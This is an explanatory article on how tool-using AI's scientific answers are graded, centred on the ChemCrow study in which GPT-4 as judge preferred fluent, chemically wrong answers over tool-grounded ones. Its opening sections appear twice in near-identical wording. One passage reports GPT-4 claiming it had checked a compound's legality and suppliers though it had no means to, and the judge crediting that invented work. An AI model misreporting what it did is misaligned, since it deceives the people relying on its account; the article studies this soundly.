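# Grading the scientific work of tool-using AI: domain experts, language-model judges and ground-truth checks

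## How a tool-using model's scientific answer is graded

Grading turns a model's output into a score. In scientific work, that output is often an answer from a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that used specialist software such as a chemical database or a reaction predictor. A person or a program then decides whether the answer is right. Claims about how capable AI systems are in science depend on these decisions, and the choice of grader can reverse a result. In the best-known comparison, the ChemCrow study of 2023–24, expert chemists preferred the answers that drew on tools, while OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as grader, gave higher scores to fluent answers written without them.

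A tool-using agent is a language model that can call outside software, read the result and continue until it gives a final answer. The answer is tool-grounded if its key facts or numbers came from the software, and unaided if it came from the model's training alone.

### From the request to the final answer

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines some useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies between runs. The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the complete record of a trial, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether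 the reservation exists in the database.

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent" to ChemCrow, an agent they had built from GPT-4 and 18 chemistry tools. The model starts with the request and a list of the tools that describes each one and the input it takes. It writes a thought about what to do next, then the name of a tool and the input for it. Text generation then pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text under the heading "Observation". The model continues with its next thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

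Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) list the main tool calls for this kind of request in the preprint of the same title. A web or literature search finds a suitable compound, here the common repellent DEET. A tool named Name2SMILES converts the name into SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule's structure as a line of text. DEET becomes CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, where letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and the two matching 1s mark where a ring closes. The next tool, ReactionPlanner, uses that string for retrosynthesis, which is planning a route backwards from the target molecule to simpler materials that a chemist can buy. A last tool sends the procedure to RoboRXN, IBM Research's cloud-operated robotic laboratory. The laboratory's software sometimes rejects a procedure with a message such as "not enough solvent". The agent receives that message as another observation and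 can adjust the quantity and resubmit.

The loop comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t, the agent picks its next action based on a context c_t, which contains all the observations and actions so far. *ReAct* expands the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from A, such as a database query, returns an observation. An action from L is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and only adds to the context for the next step. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) sets out the same loop, in nearly the same notation, for industrial 3D printing.

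A grader can check the model's claims against an observation, which is text that another program produced, whereas a thought is another claim by the model.

### Who or what gives the grade

Suppose the agent now reports that it has found a repellent, planned a route and made the compound. An expert grader, meaning a person trained in the field, can read the report and decide whether a chemist would accept the route. A language-model judge does the same job from a prompt containing the request, the answer and some grading instructions, and it returns a grade, usually with reasons. A ground-truth check tests the answer against something other than opinion, such as a recomputation, a database record or an experiment. For the DEET that the robot made, Bran and colleagues had a mass spectrometry reading of 192.14, against a calculated value of 192. That reading alone can't identify the compound,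 because DEET's isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) have the same mass. It is convincing partly because a chemist knows what went into the reactor.

Anthropic sorts graders a little differently, into code, models and humans. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that don't fit the expected pattern. Models can grade free-form text, but their grades vary from run to run and need calibration against people. Human experts are the standard for the other two, but they are slow and expensive. These categories don't exactly match the ones above. A script that compares an answer with a stored string is code, but its grade is only as reliable as the person who wrote the string, and a ground-truth check may need a laboratory and no code.

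Evaluators can divide the grading of one answer among several graders. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for this, developed for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. A judge scores a quality only if a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted) can define it, and code checks anything that needs ground truth. For example, a judge might score how clearly the repellent report explains its route, while a program checks whether the SMILES string belongs to DEET.

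An evaluator can then combine the individual grades into a score by requiring every grader to pass the answer, or by adding up weighted grades and setting a threshold. If the agent repeats the task, the evaluator must also choose whether to measure how often it succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. An agent with a 75% chance of success per trial has about a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries, but about a 42% chance of three in a row. Readers therefore need to know which measure a published percentage uses before they can interpret it.

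### Formats for asking the question

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set the names now used for the main grading formats. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format is called reference-guided when the judge also receives a known or agreed correct answer for comparison.

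Side-by-side comparison picks up small differences that a mark out of ten would miss. But it gets expensive, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 190 for 20. It also gives only a ranking, and a chemist who prefers one of two routes may think that neither would work. Single scores rate each answer separately, but Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. A single score can also combine several qualities. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses one mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, so a clear but wrong answer can still earn points.

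Giving the judge a reference answer greatly reduced its errors in an early test. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to 10 maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the standard prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. The count fell to 6 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first, and to 3 with a reference answer. Lack of ability does not fully explain the 14 errors, because in at least one case GPT-4 solved the problem when asked separately but was misled by the wrong answer when judging. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are weak evidence about current judges, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still recommends a reference for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) breaks the reference into grading notes, one for each subgoal of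 the task, and takes the majority vote of repeated judge runs. The resulting grades closely matched a human rater's.

Human graders also benefit from references. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about simulated production lines, two experts rated thirty answers with access to the simulation data and the correct answers. Neither saw the other's ratings or those of the model judges. The experts' agreement with each other served as the realistic ceiling for any judge.

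A reference answer can also mislead a grader that treats it as the only correct one. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) warns in its grading prompt that the reference may not be the only possible answer and merely shows the standard of a high-level response.

### Why these answers are harder to grade than exam answers

Unlike an exam question, which usually has one correct answer, the repellent request has many. It does not name a compound, so a repellent other than DEET would satisfy it, and DEET itself can be made by more than one workable route. A grader with one reference route has to judge whether a different route is also acceptable. Exact matching handles such variation badly even on simple trivia. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of their agent's answers to questions that required several Wikipedia lookups. The agent ran on a 2022 Google model. Of the answers that an exact-match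 program had marked wrong, 29% were correct but did not precisely match the stored label. Stronger models can also find valid solutions that the test's designers did not expect. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but was marked as failing. Anthropic advises keeping only tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. That is sensible, but I suspect it also removes much of what scientists would most like to know about.

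## How a tool-using model's scientific answer is graded

Grading turns an AI model's output into a score. In scientific work, the output is often an answer that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, has reached using specialist software such as a chemical database or a reaction predictor. A person or a program then decides whether the answer is right. Claims about how capable AI systems are in science depend on these decisions, and the choice of grader can reverse a result. In the best-known comparison, the ChemCrow study of 2023–24, expert chemists preferred the answers produced with tools, while OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as grader, gave higher ratings to fluent answers written without them.

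A tool-using agent is a language model that can call outside software, read the result and continue until it gives a final answer. That answer is tool-grounded if its key facts or numbers came from the software. An unaided answer comes from the model's training alone.

### From the request to the final answer

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines several useful terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The trace, also called the transcript or trajectory, is the complete record of a trial, including the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether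 the reservation exists in the database.

In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) gave the request "Plan and execute the synthesis of an insect repellent" to ChemCrow, an agent they had built from GPT-4 and 18 chemistry tools. The model starts with the request and a list of the tools, which describes each tool and the input it expects. It writes a thought about what to do next, then the name of a tool and the input for it. Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text under the heading "Observation". The model then writes its next thought, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

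In their 2023 preprint of the same title, Bran, Cox and colleagues list the main tool calls for this kind of request. A web or literature search finds a suitable compound, here the common insect repellent DEET. A tool named Name2SMILES converts the name into SMILES, a notation for representing a molecule's structure as a line of text. DEET becomes CCN(CC)C(=O)c1cccc(C)c1, where letters stand for atoms, parentheses for branches, and the two 1s mark where a ring closes. ReactionPlanner then uses that string for retrosynthesis, which means planning a route backwards from the target molecule to simpler materials that a chemist can buy. A last tool sends the procedure to RoboRXN, a robotic laboratory that IBM Research operates over the cloud. The laboratory's software sometimes rejects a procedure with a message such as "not enough solvent". The agent receives the message and can adjust the quantity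 and resubmit.

The loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*. At step t, the agent chooses its next action based on its context c_t, which consists of all the observations and actions so far. Yao and colleagues enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from A, such as a database query, returns an observation. An action from L is a thought, which only adds to the context and changes nothing outside the model. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) sets out the same loop, in nearly the same notation, for work on industrial 3D printing.

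A grader can check the model's claims against an observation, which is text that some other program produced, but not against a thought, which is one more claim by the model.

### Who or what gives the grade

Suppose the agent now reports that it has found a repellent, planned a route and made the compound. An expert grader, meaning a person trained in the field, can read the report and decide whether a chemist would accept the route. A language-model judge is given the request, the answer and grading instructions in a prompt, and it returns a grade, usually with reasons. A ground-truth check tests the answer against something other than opinion, such as a recomputation, a database record or an experiment. For the DEET that the robot made, Bran and colleagues had a mass spectrometry reading of 192.14, against a calculated value of 192. The reading alone doesn't prove that the compound is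 DEET, because DEET's isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) have the same mass. It is convincing partly because a chemist knows what went into the reactor.

Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and humans. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it fails valid answers that do not fit the expected pattern. Models can grade free-form text, but their grades vary from run to run and need calibration against those of human experts, who are slow and expensive. Grading with code is not the same as checking against ground truth. A script that compares an answer with a stored string is reliable only if the person who wrote the string got it right, and a ground-truth check may need a laboratory and no code.

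Evaluators can divide the grading of one answer among several graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for this, developed for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. A judge scores only qualities that a rubric (a written list of criteria, often weighted) can define, and code handles anything that needs a ground-truth check. Under that rule, a judge might score how clearly the repellent report explains its route, while a program checks whether the SMILES string belongs to DEET.

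To combine individual grades into a score, an evaluator may require every grader to pass the answer, or add up weighted grades and set a threshold. If the agent repeats the task, the evaluator must also choose whether to report its chance of succeeding at least once or its chance of succeeding every time. For an agent with a 75% chance of success per trial, these are about 98% and 42% over three trials. Readers can therefore learn little from a published percentage unless they know which kind it is.

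### Formats for asking the question

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) name the grading formats in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In single-answer grading, the grader scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, the grader sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format is reference-guided if the grader also gets a reference answer, which is a known or agreed correct answer to compare with.

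Side-by-side comparison picks up small differences that a mark out of ten would miss. But the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems, from 45 pairs for 10 systems to 190 for 20. Comparison also gives only a ranking, so a chemist may prefer one of two routes for making a repellent while thinking that neither would work. Single scores rate each answer separately, but Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. They can also mix several qualities in one number. The sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for one mark from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together, so a clear but wrong answer can still get points.

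Giving the judge a reference answer greatly reduced its errors in an early test. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to 10 maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, for 20 judgements in total. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 with the standard prompt, in 6 when asked to reason step by step, and in 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the misjudged problems on its own, but the wrong answer misled it. Twenty judgements by a 2023 model are weak evidence about current judges, but references are still recommended and used. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends one for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) breaks the reference into grading notes, one for each subgoal of the task, and takes the majority vote of repeated judge runs.

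Human graders also work from references. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about simulated production processes, two experts rated thirty answers with access to the simulation data and the correct answer to each question. Neither saw the other's ratings or those of the model judges. The study used the level of agreement between the two experts as the highest that any judge could realistically be expected to reach.

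A reference answer makes grading worse when the grader treats it as the only correct answer. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) includes a warning in its grading prompt that other answers may be possible and that the reference only shows the standard of a high-level response.

### Why these answers are harder to grade than exam answers

Unlike most exam questions, the repellent request has more than one correct answer. It does not name a compound, so a repellent other than DEET would satisfy it, and DEET can be made by more than one route. A grader who has only one reference route must judge whether a different route would also work.

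Exact matching grades tool-using models poorly even on trivia. Yao and colleagues checked a sample of their agent's answers to questions that need several Wikipedia lookups. The agent ran on a 2022 Google model. Of the sampled answers that failed an exact match, 29% were right but differed from the stored label. Stronger models can also fail a test by finding a better solution than the expected one. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy that served the user better than the expected solution, and the test recorded a failure. Anthropic advises writing tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. That is sensible, but it would also rule out many open questions that scientists care about.

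The fact that settles the grade may be in the trace and nowhere else. Bran and colleagues ran ChemCrow five times on one question, which asked for the products of the same starting material with two different catalysts and an explanation of the difference. By their account the tools gave the correct products every time. In two of the five runs the model then misread a SMILES string, took a molecule without a double bond for one that has it, and built its explanation on the mistake. Somebody who reads only the final answer finds a coherent paragraph of chemistry. Somebody with the trace can compare one line of tool output with one sentence. (All five answers also call the other product a "cis-alkene". That is loose at best, because a double bond at the end of a chain, as here, has no cis and trans forms.)

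A grader who sees only final answers will also pass correct answers that came from faulty traces. Yao and colleagues sampled correct answers from a model and found that 6% rested on invented facts or reasoning when it used tools, compared with 14% when it reasoned without them.

A wrong tool output looks like a right one. Suppose Name2SMILES had returned CCN(CC)C(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1. This string differs from the one for DEET only in the position of a single c, but it describes a different molecule. ReactionPlanner would plan a good route to it, the mass spectrometer would still read 192, and nothing in the final report would look odd. Predictions are even harder to grade because they can be partly right. In another experiment, ChemCrow trained a statistical model and used it to propose a new dye-like molecule that should absorb light at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the molecule and measured 336.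 Bran and colleagues counted this as approximately the desired property, but a grader with a tighter tolerance would have counted it as a miss.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

Before a language-model judge stands in for a chemist, evaluators have both grade the same sample of answers. Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the two grades match. It runs high whenever one grade is very common, since two graders who pass almost everything will often coincide without reading anything. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement to expect from chance:

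kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

To find the chance term, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) spells out, multiply the share of answers to which one grader gives a particular grade by the share to which the other gives it, and add up the products over all grades. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Take 100 answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
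| Expert passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Expert fails | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge and the expert agree on 80 of the 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each passes 70% and fails 30%, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Kappa treats the 10 answers that only the judge passed the same as the 10 that only the expert passed, although accepting a wrong result and rejecting a right one can have very different consequences.

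Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely when nearly all the grades are the same. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), language-model judges from three companies checked research plans for ethical problems. They agreed on more than 90% of the plans, but kappa was under 0.25 because nearly all the plans were ethically sound. If two graders both pass 93 of 100 plans, both fail 1, and each pass 3 that the other fails, they agree 94% of the time but kappa is about 0.22. A low kappa in such a case may mean only that the sample had too few bad plans to test the judges on. The judges' kappas were also low, under 0.35, on whether a plan overlooked flaws or justified its rationale well, which the study attributes to the subjectivity of those questions.

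Measuring agreement on scaled scores requires one more adjustment, because small disagreements should count less than large ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check its judges. On a five-level score for the structure of a proposed law, the judge and experts gave the same score only 66.7% of the time. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, was 0.84, within the range of 0.74 to 0.90 for pairs of experts. On whether a law was valid, the judge's kappa was 0.82, at the very bottom of the experts' range for that judgment.

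Some studies also report macro F1. For each possible grade, it takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's uses of that grade that were right) and recall (the share of cases deserving that grade that the judge found). It then averages the results, weighting each grade equally. In the table above, macro F1 is about 0.76. Kappa and macro F1 can rank graders differently. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, OpenAI's o4-mini reached a kappa of 0.603 with the experts, slightly above the 0.589 between the experts themselves, but its macro F1 was 0.801, below the experts' 0.813.

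These human baselines differ so much that no single kappa can serve as a pass mark. Pairs of human graders in *Judge's Verdict* averaged 0.801, so a judge at 0.60 would fall well short there but would match the human graders on *PRBench*. Agreement also depends on what the graders are asked. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, which uses separate notes for each subgoal, reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 between judge and human. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), where people and judges graded 117 agent traces, kappa on the development set was 0.82 for whether the agent kept to its plan and 0.64 for whether its reasoning was logically consistent.

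High agreement among judges does little to show that their grades are correct, because judges with the same bias will give the same wrong grade. DeShong and colleagues therefore use agreement between judges only to screen out poor candidates. In the last stage of their procedure, which they have proposed but not yet carried out, experts grade the answers without seeing any judge's scores.

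## The ChemCrow study, where chemists and GPT-4 disagreed

In the ChemCrow study's best-known result, chemists preferred the tool-grounded answers and GPT-4 preferred the unaided ones. That result does not appear in the first version of the study, which Bran and colleagues posted as a preprint in April 2023. They revised it that year and published the paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2024. Between versions, they changed the tools, the tasks, the human graders and the instructions to GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4's verdict also changed, from a near tie to a preference for the unaided answers.

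### The first preprint

ChemCrow ran on GPT-4 and had 13 tools in April 2023. Bran and colleagues tried it on 12 requests, such as planning the synthesis of a drug or proposing a new molecule with no known toxicity. For comparison, they gave the same requests to GPT-4 without tools.

The authors graded the answers themselves on a ten-point scale, using a rubric, their knowledge of chemistry and any software that helped. For factual accuracy, GPT-4 averaged 4.79 and ChemCrow 9.25. For completing the task, GPT-4 averaged 6.87 and ChemCrow 9.62. The authors had built ChemCrow, and they wrote that an impartial team of chemists should repeat the comparison as an A/B experiment.

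Bran and colleagues also gave each pair of answers to a separate instance of GPT-4. They prompted it to act as a chemistry teacher and grade two students only on "the quality and clarity of the thought process" and on whether the solution addressed the whole problem. It gave each student a grade from 1 to 10, with reasons. They did not ask it to check whether the chemistry was right, and they acknowledged that it lacked the chemistry knowledge to assess accuracy. The two systems received nearly equal grades on these criteria.

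### What the judge rewarded

Despite the near tie overall, the grades for individual requests differed widely in both directions. The first preprint includes many of the full answers and the judge's comments, so readers can check the chemistry. The table gives the judge's grades for eight requests and one fault in each of GPT-4's answers. Bran and colleagues reported the fault in the atorvastatin route, and the others can be identified from the answers themselves.

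| Request | ChemCrow | GPT-4 | A fault in GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug | 9 | 6 | The route is wrong overall |
| Make paracetamol and price the ingredients | 8 | 9 | The ingredients contain no nitrogen, but paracetamol does |
| Compare the products from two catalysts | 7 | 9 | It names the same product twice |
| Find a relative of paracetamol without one chemical group | 9 | 7 | It gives the new molecule the wrong name |
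| Find a novel, non-toxic relative of the antibiotic trovafloxacin | 9 | 7 | It starts from the wrong structure |
| Predict whether two compounds react cleanly | 7 | 9 | It misclassifies one of the compounds |
| List safety data for making THC | 9 | 5 | It declines to give most of the data |
| Find a relative of a nerve agent and a supplier | 7 | 9 | It reports checks that it had no means of making |

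Each system leads on four of the eight. ChemCrow averages 8.1 and GPT-4 7.6.

Paracetamol is the easiest case to check. ChemCrow proposed the standard reaction between 4-aminophenol and acetic anhydride. GPT-4 proposed phenol and acetic anhydride, which cannot work because neither contains the nitrogen atom that paracetamol needs. The judge still gave GPT-4 the higher grade and marked the missing 4-aminophenol method as a minor omission. ChemCrow lost marks for not pricing the acetic anhydride and not discussing safety. Its price tool had reported that this common chemical was not for sale, an odd result for which a chemist might also have deducted marks.

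Bran and colleagues later ran the question about two catalysts five times to test ChemCrow's consistency. In the first preprint, ChemCrow correctly answered that one catalyst gives an alkene, with a double bond, and the other an alkane, without one. GPT-4 gave 1-chloro-4-vinylbenzene as the product in both cases and attributed the supposed difference to cis and trans forms, which this molecule does not have. The judge praised GPT-4's detailed explanation and criticised ChemCrow for relying on SMILES and registry numbers. The criticism had some basis, since the request asked for chemical names where possible, but it was about how ChemCrow presented a correct result.

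In a task outside the table, the judge commented on accuracy without being asked and got it wrong. The task was to find the boiling point of the product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol. ChemCrow named isoamyl alcohol and gave 130 °C, which is right for one of the two products. GPT-4 named isoamyl alcohol as a by-product and ethyl isovalerate as the main product. Its own formulas don't balance, with nine carbon atoms in the starting materials and twelve in the products. The second product is actually ethyl acetate. GPT-4 correctly pointed out that the reaction needs a catalyst and would not go to completion. But the judge wrote that GPT-4 had "correctly identified" ethyl isovalerate, and it called the accuracy of ChemCrow's answer questionable.

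The judge also gave credit for work that never happened. Bran and colleagues took the nerve agent task from OpenAI's safety testing of GPT-4. In its answer, GPT-4 without tools wrote that it had checked a compound's legality and could not find a supplier, though it had no way to check legality or search for suppliers. The judge took the remark about suppliers as a sign that GPT-4 had tried to find one. ChemCrow had looked up its compound with a price tool, but it lost marks for errors in its tool calls.

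Even when the judge preferred the better answer, its reasons could be wrong. In the task about the relative of paracetamol, the judge marked GPT-4 down for not planning a synthesis, but the request required one only if the molecule cost more than $500, and GPT-4 had estimated far less. The judge also missed a mistake in the same answer, which called the new molecule catechol but gave the SMILES string for hydroquinone, a different compound.

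In the prediction task, the judge gave the higher grade to the weaker of two doubtful answers. One starting compound was a tertiary bromide, in which the carbon holding the bromine is attached to three other carbons. GPT-4's answer misidentified it as primary, meaning attached to one, a difference that largely determines how such a compound reacts. Both answers predicted that the reaction would run without problems, but a chemist might well disagree, because tertiary bromides readily lose hydrogen bromide and form an alkene instead. ChemCrow got the lower grade because its searches for information on compatible chemical groups had failed and its answer reported this.

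The judge repeatedly gave the lower grade to the answer it found to be missing part of what the task requested. This standard can penalise an agent for using its tools honestly, because a search that finds nothing leaves a gap in the agent's record, while a model without tools can fill the same gap with a plausible sentence. GPT-4 also lost marks this way when it admitted that it could not search databases for trovafloxacin, and when it declined to give data on THC. The judge's comments on failed searches show that it was reading ChemCrow's tool calls as well as its conclusions, so it was comparing a working log with finished prose.

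### The panel of four chemists

Bran and colleagues then made many of the changes they had recommended. A revised preprint described 17 tools and 14 tasks, and the October 2023 version raised the number of tools to 18. The new task set omitted the THC and nerve agent tasks and included syntheses of several catalysts. One task, on a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, has no scores because ChemCrow's safety check stopped the run, which left 13 tasks for comparison.

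Four expert chemists now did the human grading. They scored each answer on its chemistry, its reasoning and how fully it completed the task, and said which of the two answers to each task they found more satisfying. In the supplement to the published paper, Bran and colleagues describe two steps to conceal which system had written which answer. They randomised the order of the two answers, and they added a step that summarised ChemCrow's output to remove its telltale sequence of thoughts, actions and observations.

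The judge, now called EvaluatorGPT, had slightly different instructions. It was told to grade whether an answer addressed the task and whether the overall thought process was correct, and to comment on strengths, weaknesses and possible improvements. Asking for a "correct" thought process was stricter than asking for "quality and clarity", but the criteria still did not mention chemical facts.

The chemists scored ChemCrow higher on all three criteria, while EvaluatorGPT scored GPT-4 higher on average. According to Bran and colleagues, EvaluatorGPT typically based its grades on how fluent and complete the answers seemed. But the chemists preferred GPT-4's answers on familiar molecules such as DEET, paracetamol and aspirin, where it could use what it had memorised to write a fuller answer. ChemCrow's advantage was clearest on harder or less familiar tasks. On the question about two catalysts,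 both kinds of grader scored GPT-4 slightly higher, giving it 9.9 and 10 against ChemCrow's 9 and 9.5. GPT-4's answer to nearly the same question in the first preprint was plainly wrong, so its answer this time was presumably better.

The authors' conclusions about the judge also changed between versions. In the first preprint, they called GPT-4 unusable for benchmarking language models. In the revised text, they limited this claim to evaluations where factuality plays a key role. The revised abstract said that GPT-4 as an evaluator "cannot distinguish" clearly wrong answers from ChemCrow's. This is milder than the finding in the body of the paper, where the judge preferred GPT-4's answers on average.

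The published paper's abstract does not mention the judge's failure or its disagreement with the chemists. Bran and colleagues write there that their evaluation, "including both LLM and expert assessments", demonstrates ChemCrow's effectiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the LLM judge rating the other system higher.

### Takemoto's catalyst and atorvastatin

The later versions examine one disagreement in detail, over the synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst, a small organic molecule that speeds up a reaction and favours one of the two mirror-image forms of the product. Its central thiourea group is a carbon atom bonded to one sulphur and two nitrogens. One nitrogen carries a benzene ring with two CF3 groups. The other carries a cyclohexane ring (six carbons), and the neighbouring ring carbon holds a dimethylamino group (a nitrogen with two methyl groups). The catalyst is itself chiral, meaning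 it differs from its mirror image, so a synthesis route must also produce the right form.

ChemCrow proposed a single step that combines an amine with an isothiocyanate, a compound with a reactive N=C=S group. The amine already contains the cyclohexane ring and the dimethylamino group, and the isothiocyanate has the benzene ring and its CF3 groups. A chemist stirs them in the solvent THF at 25 °C for 24 hours. The amine's free amino group attaches to the central carbon of the N=C=S group, which creates the thiourea. ChemCrow also gave quantities and told the chemist to concentrate and purify the product. The robotic laboratory ran the same coupling for the study.

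GPT-4 proposed six steps, starting from a cyclohexane ring with a dimethylamino group and an alcohol group. The first step adds a protecting group to the alcohol, a temporary cap that keeps it from reacting. The second converts the amine into an isothiocyanate. The third and fourth protect the amino group on the benzene ring that carries the CF3 groups, then convert it into a thiourea. The fifth joins the two halves, and the sixth removes the protecting groups.

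GPT-4 named Takemoto's catalyst as the final product, but its route would not produce it. The starting ring has only one nitrogen, in the dimethylamino group, and the second step uses that nitrogen to make the isothiocyanate. No later step puts a dimethylamino group back. When the last step removes the cap, it leaves an alcohol on the ring where the target needs the dimethylamino group.

In Bran and colleagues' published expert analysis, the first objection to the overall route is that it does not lead to the product. The protection steps were unnecessary, and the route risked losing the chirality of an intermediate. Software could not parse some of the chemical names. In the first step, for instance, the text describes adding a silicon-based protecting group to an alcohol, but the product's name describes a ring containing silicon and oxygen.

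EvaluatorGPT gave GPT-4's answer the higher grade. It wrote that the answer "addresses stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and "demonstrates a deep understanding of organic synthesis". The experts, however, saw a risk in the stereochemistry (the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space) and considered the protecting groups unnecessary. EvaluatorGPT seems to have graded the answer on its use of advanced synthesis vocabulary.

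The judge did not always prefer the unaided answer. On the atorvastatin task in the first preprint, it gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 6, which agreed with Bran and colleagues' own analysis. They found that GPT-4's plan was wrong overall, even though the molecule is well known, and that it lost track of how far the synthesis had progressed. They said its general outline might still be useful to a chemist, though perhaps only because GPT-4 had memorised published routes to the drug.

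ChemCrow also made a mistake when Bran and colleagues extended the atorvastatin request to ask whether making the drug was cheaper than buying it. Its tools returned prices of $9 for 250 mg of the main ingredient, $63 for 500 ml of a solvent and $19 for 100 mg of an acid. ChemCrow added these up to $91, compared the total with $6 for 1 mg of atorvastatin and concluded that buying was cheaper. But at that price, $91 would buy only about 15 mg of the drug. Every figure came from a tool and the addition was right, but the conclusion did not follow because the prices were for different amounts.

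### Other explanations for the disagreement

The chemists and the judge used different criteria, which could explain part of the gap. In the first preprint, ChemCrow led by 4.46 points on accuracy but only 2.75 on completion, which was one of the judge's criteria, so a judge that ignored accuracy should find a smaller difference. But the chemists in the later study also preferred ChemCrow on reasoning and completion, which EvaluatorGPT was supposed to assess too. The boiling-point task also counts against this explanation, because the judge commented on correctness there and was wrong. Still, Bran and colleagues do not describe explicitly instructing the judge to check the chemistry, so the study cannot show how many errors GPT-4 would have caught with that instruction.

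The two kinds of grader also saw different material. The chemists received a sheet on which software had drawn the molecules and reactions in each answer, while EvaluatorGPT may have seen only text. A missing dimethylamino group is visible in a drawing, but a reader of the text has to work it out from the names. Some of GPT-4's answers needed what Bran and colleagues call "significant human interpretation" before they could be drawn, because a name and the description of the reaction did not match and the text allowed several readings. The chemists' grades for those answers therefore depended partly on how the people preparing the sheet had understood them. We can't tell from the published scores whether those interpretations helped or hurt GPT-4. The difference in material doesn't excuse EvaluatorGPT's mistakes about paracetamol and the boiling point, however, since those can be seen in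 the names and formulas.

The study probably did not fully hide which system wrote each answer. ChemCrow's route to Takemoto's catalyst lists exact amounts and short laboratory instructions, while GPT-4's is an essay on strategy with no quantities. A chemist who knew what the study was comparing could have guessed from the style which answer came from the agent, even if the answers were in random order. In the first preprint, several of GPT-4's answers opened with "As an expert chemist".

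A judge might also favour text that it wrote itself. This can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4 wrote the final answers for both systems, but it might explain some of it. ChemCrow's procedures came from a synthesis-planning tool, with a language model turning machine instructions into sentences, so they probably read less like GPT-4's usual prose than the unaided answers did. The order of the answers may also have affected the grades. In the first preprint's appendix, ChemCrow was Student 1 and GPT-4 was Student 2, so nobody can separate the effect of being read first from the effect of the answer itself.

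Bran and colleagues, who built the agent, developed the tasks with expert chemists to test how well language models use chemistry tools, which suits a system that has such tools. They acknowledge an implicit bias in the selection. The sample was also small enough to leave a lot to chance. If a coin toss decided the winner of each of the 13 tasks, one system or the other would win at least nine about 27% of the time.

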